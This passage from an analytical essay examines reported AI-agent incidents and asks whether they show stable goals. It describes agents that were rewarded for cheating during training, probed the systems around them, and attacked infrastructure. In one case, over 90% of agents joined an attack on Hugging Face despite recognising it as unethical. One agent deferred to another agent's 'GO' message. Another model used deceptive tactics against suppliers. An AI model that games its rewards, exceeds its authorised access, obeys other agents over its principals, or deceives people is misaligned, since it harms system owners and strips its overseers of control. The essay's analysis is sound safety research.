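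Training could explain such tendencies. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had sometimes unknowingly rewarded models for cheating during training. One agent got a high reward for copying the program it was supposed to recreate. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers became more common during training that contributed to the main model. The agents may have been repeating methods that had worked before. This is compatible with the first explanation, since agents can use a trained habit as part of a deliberate plan. But a habit would probably appear mainly in situations like those in training, while a planner with a fixed goal might seek access wherever it would help.

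Some agents also influenced others. One agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems outside the test. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. The first agent's decision to continue looks more like misplaced obedience than the pursuit of a final goal.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents. The company had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. When it later tested the same kind of situation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. An agent determined to pass by any means would probably not change this much because of its instructions, unless it thought it would be caught.

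OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and METR did not check these claims. METR's own investigation was also limited, because its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and could not question the main model.

The incident is strong evidence that agents with a narrow task may seek access nobody meant them to have, and can cause real harm in doing so. It is much weaker evidence that the agents involved had a stable final goal like the paperclip maximizer's.

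### They learned from people

All of these language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They can discuss paintings and explain why stealing is wrong or how cartels work. When they succeed, we can't tell from the result alone which parts of this knowledge they needed. Claude Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies may draw heavily on descriptions of real businesses, and Mythos Preview's attacks on what security experts have written.

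These results therefore can't show that a machine without human-like understanding would succeed. AlphaZero learned without human writing, but it could only play board games. We know of no system that can run a business or attack a company network without having first learned from people. Researchers could remove writing about art and ethics from a model's training data and see whether the model became worse at hacking. Removing all such writing would be hard, because fairness also comes up in contracts, news reports and complaints about vending machines.

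Having this knowledge often didn't prevent harm in the Hugging Face attack. METR looked at 533 agents that were already active on the message board when the attack began, and found that more than 90% soon joined in. It reports that agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought that helping the group's research would be useful. Thorstad's critics would predict this outcome, in which a system understands that people would object and acts anyway.

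The knowledge did influence some agents. OpenAI describes agents that called the attack clearly unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering. Some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Many of the agents were copies of the same model, so those that refused probably didn't understand ethics any better than those that joined. Which considerations they acted on may have depended on what they had just read, or on chance.

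Developers can try to make agents act more consistently on the information they have. OpenAI built a test based on the incident and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But this is OpenAI's own test, and it covers a kind of failure the company already knew about.

Newer models don't always behave better. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 again used deceptive tactics that had largely disappeared in Opus 4.8, released only weeks earlier. A shop owner who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 might have got a model that was better at business and more likely to lie to suppliers.
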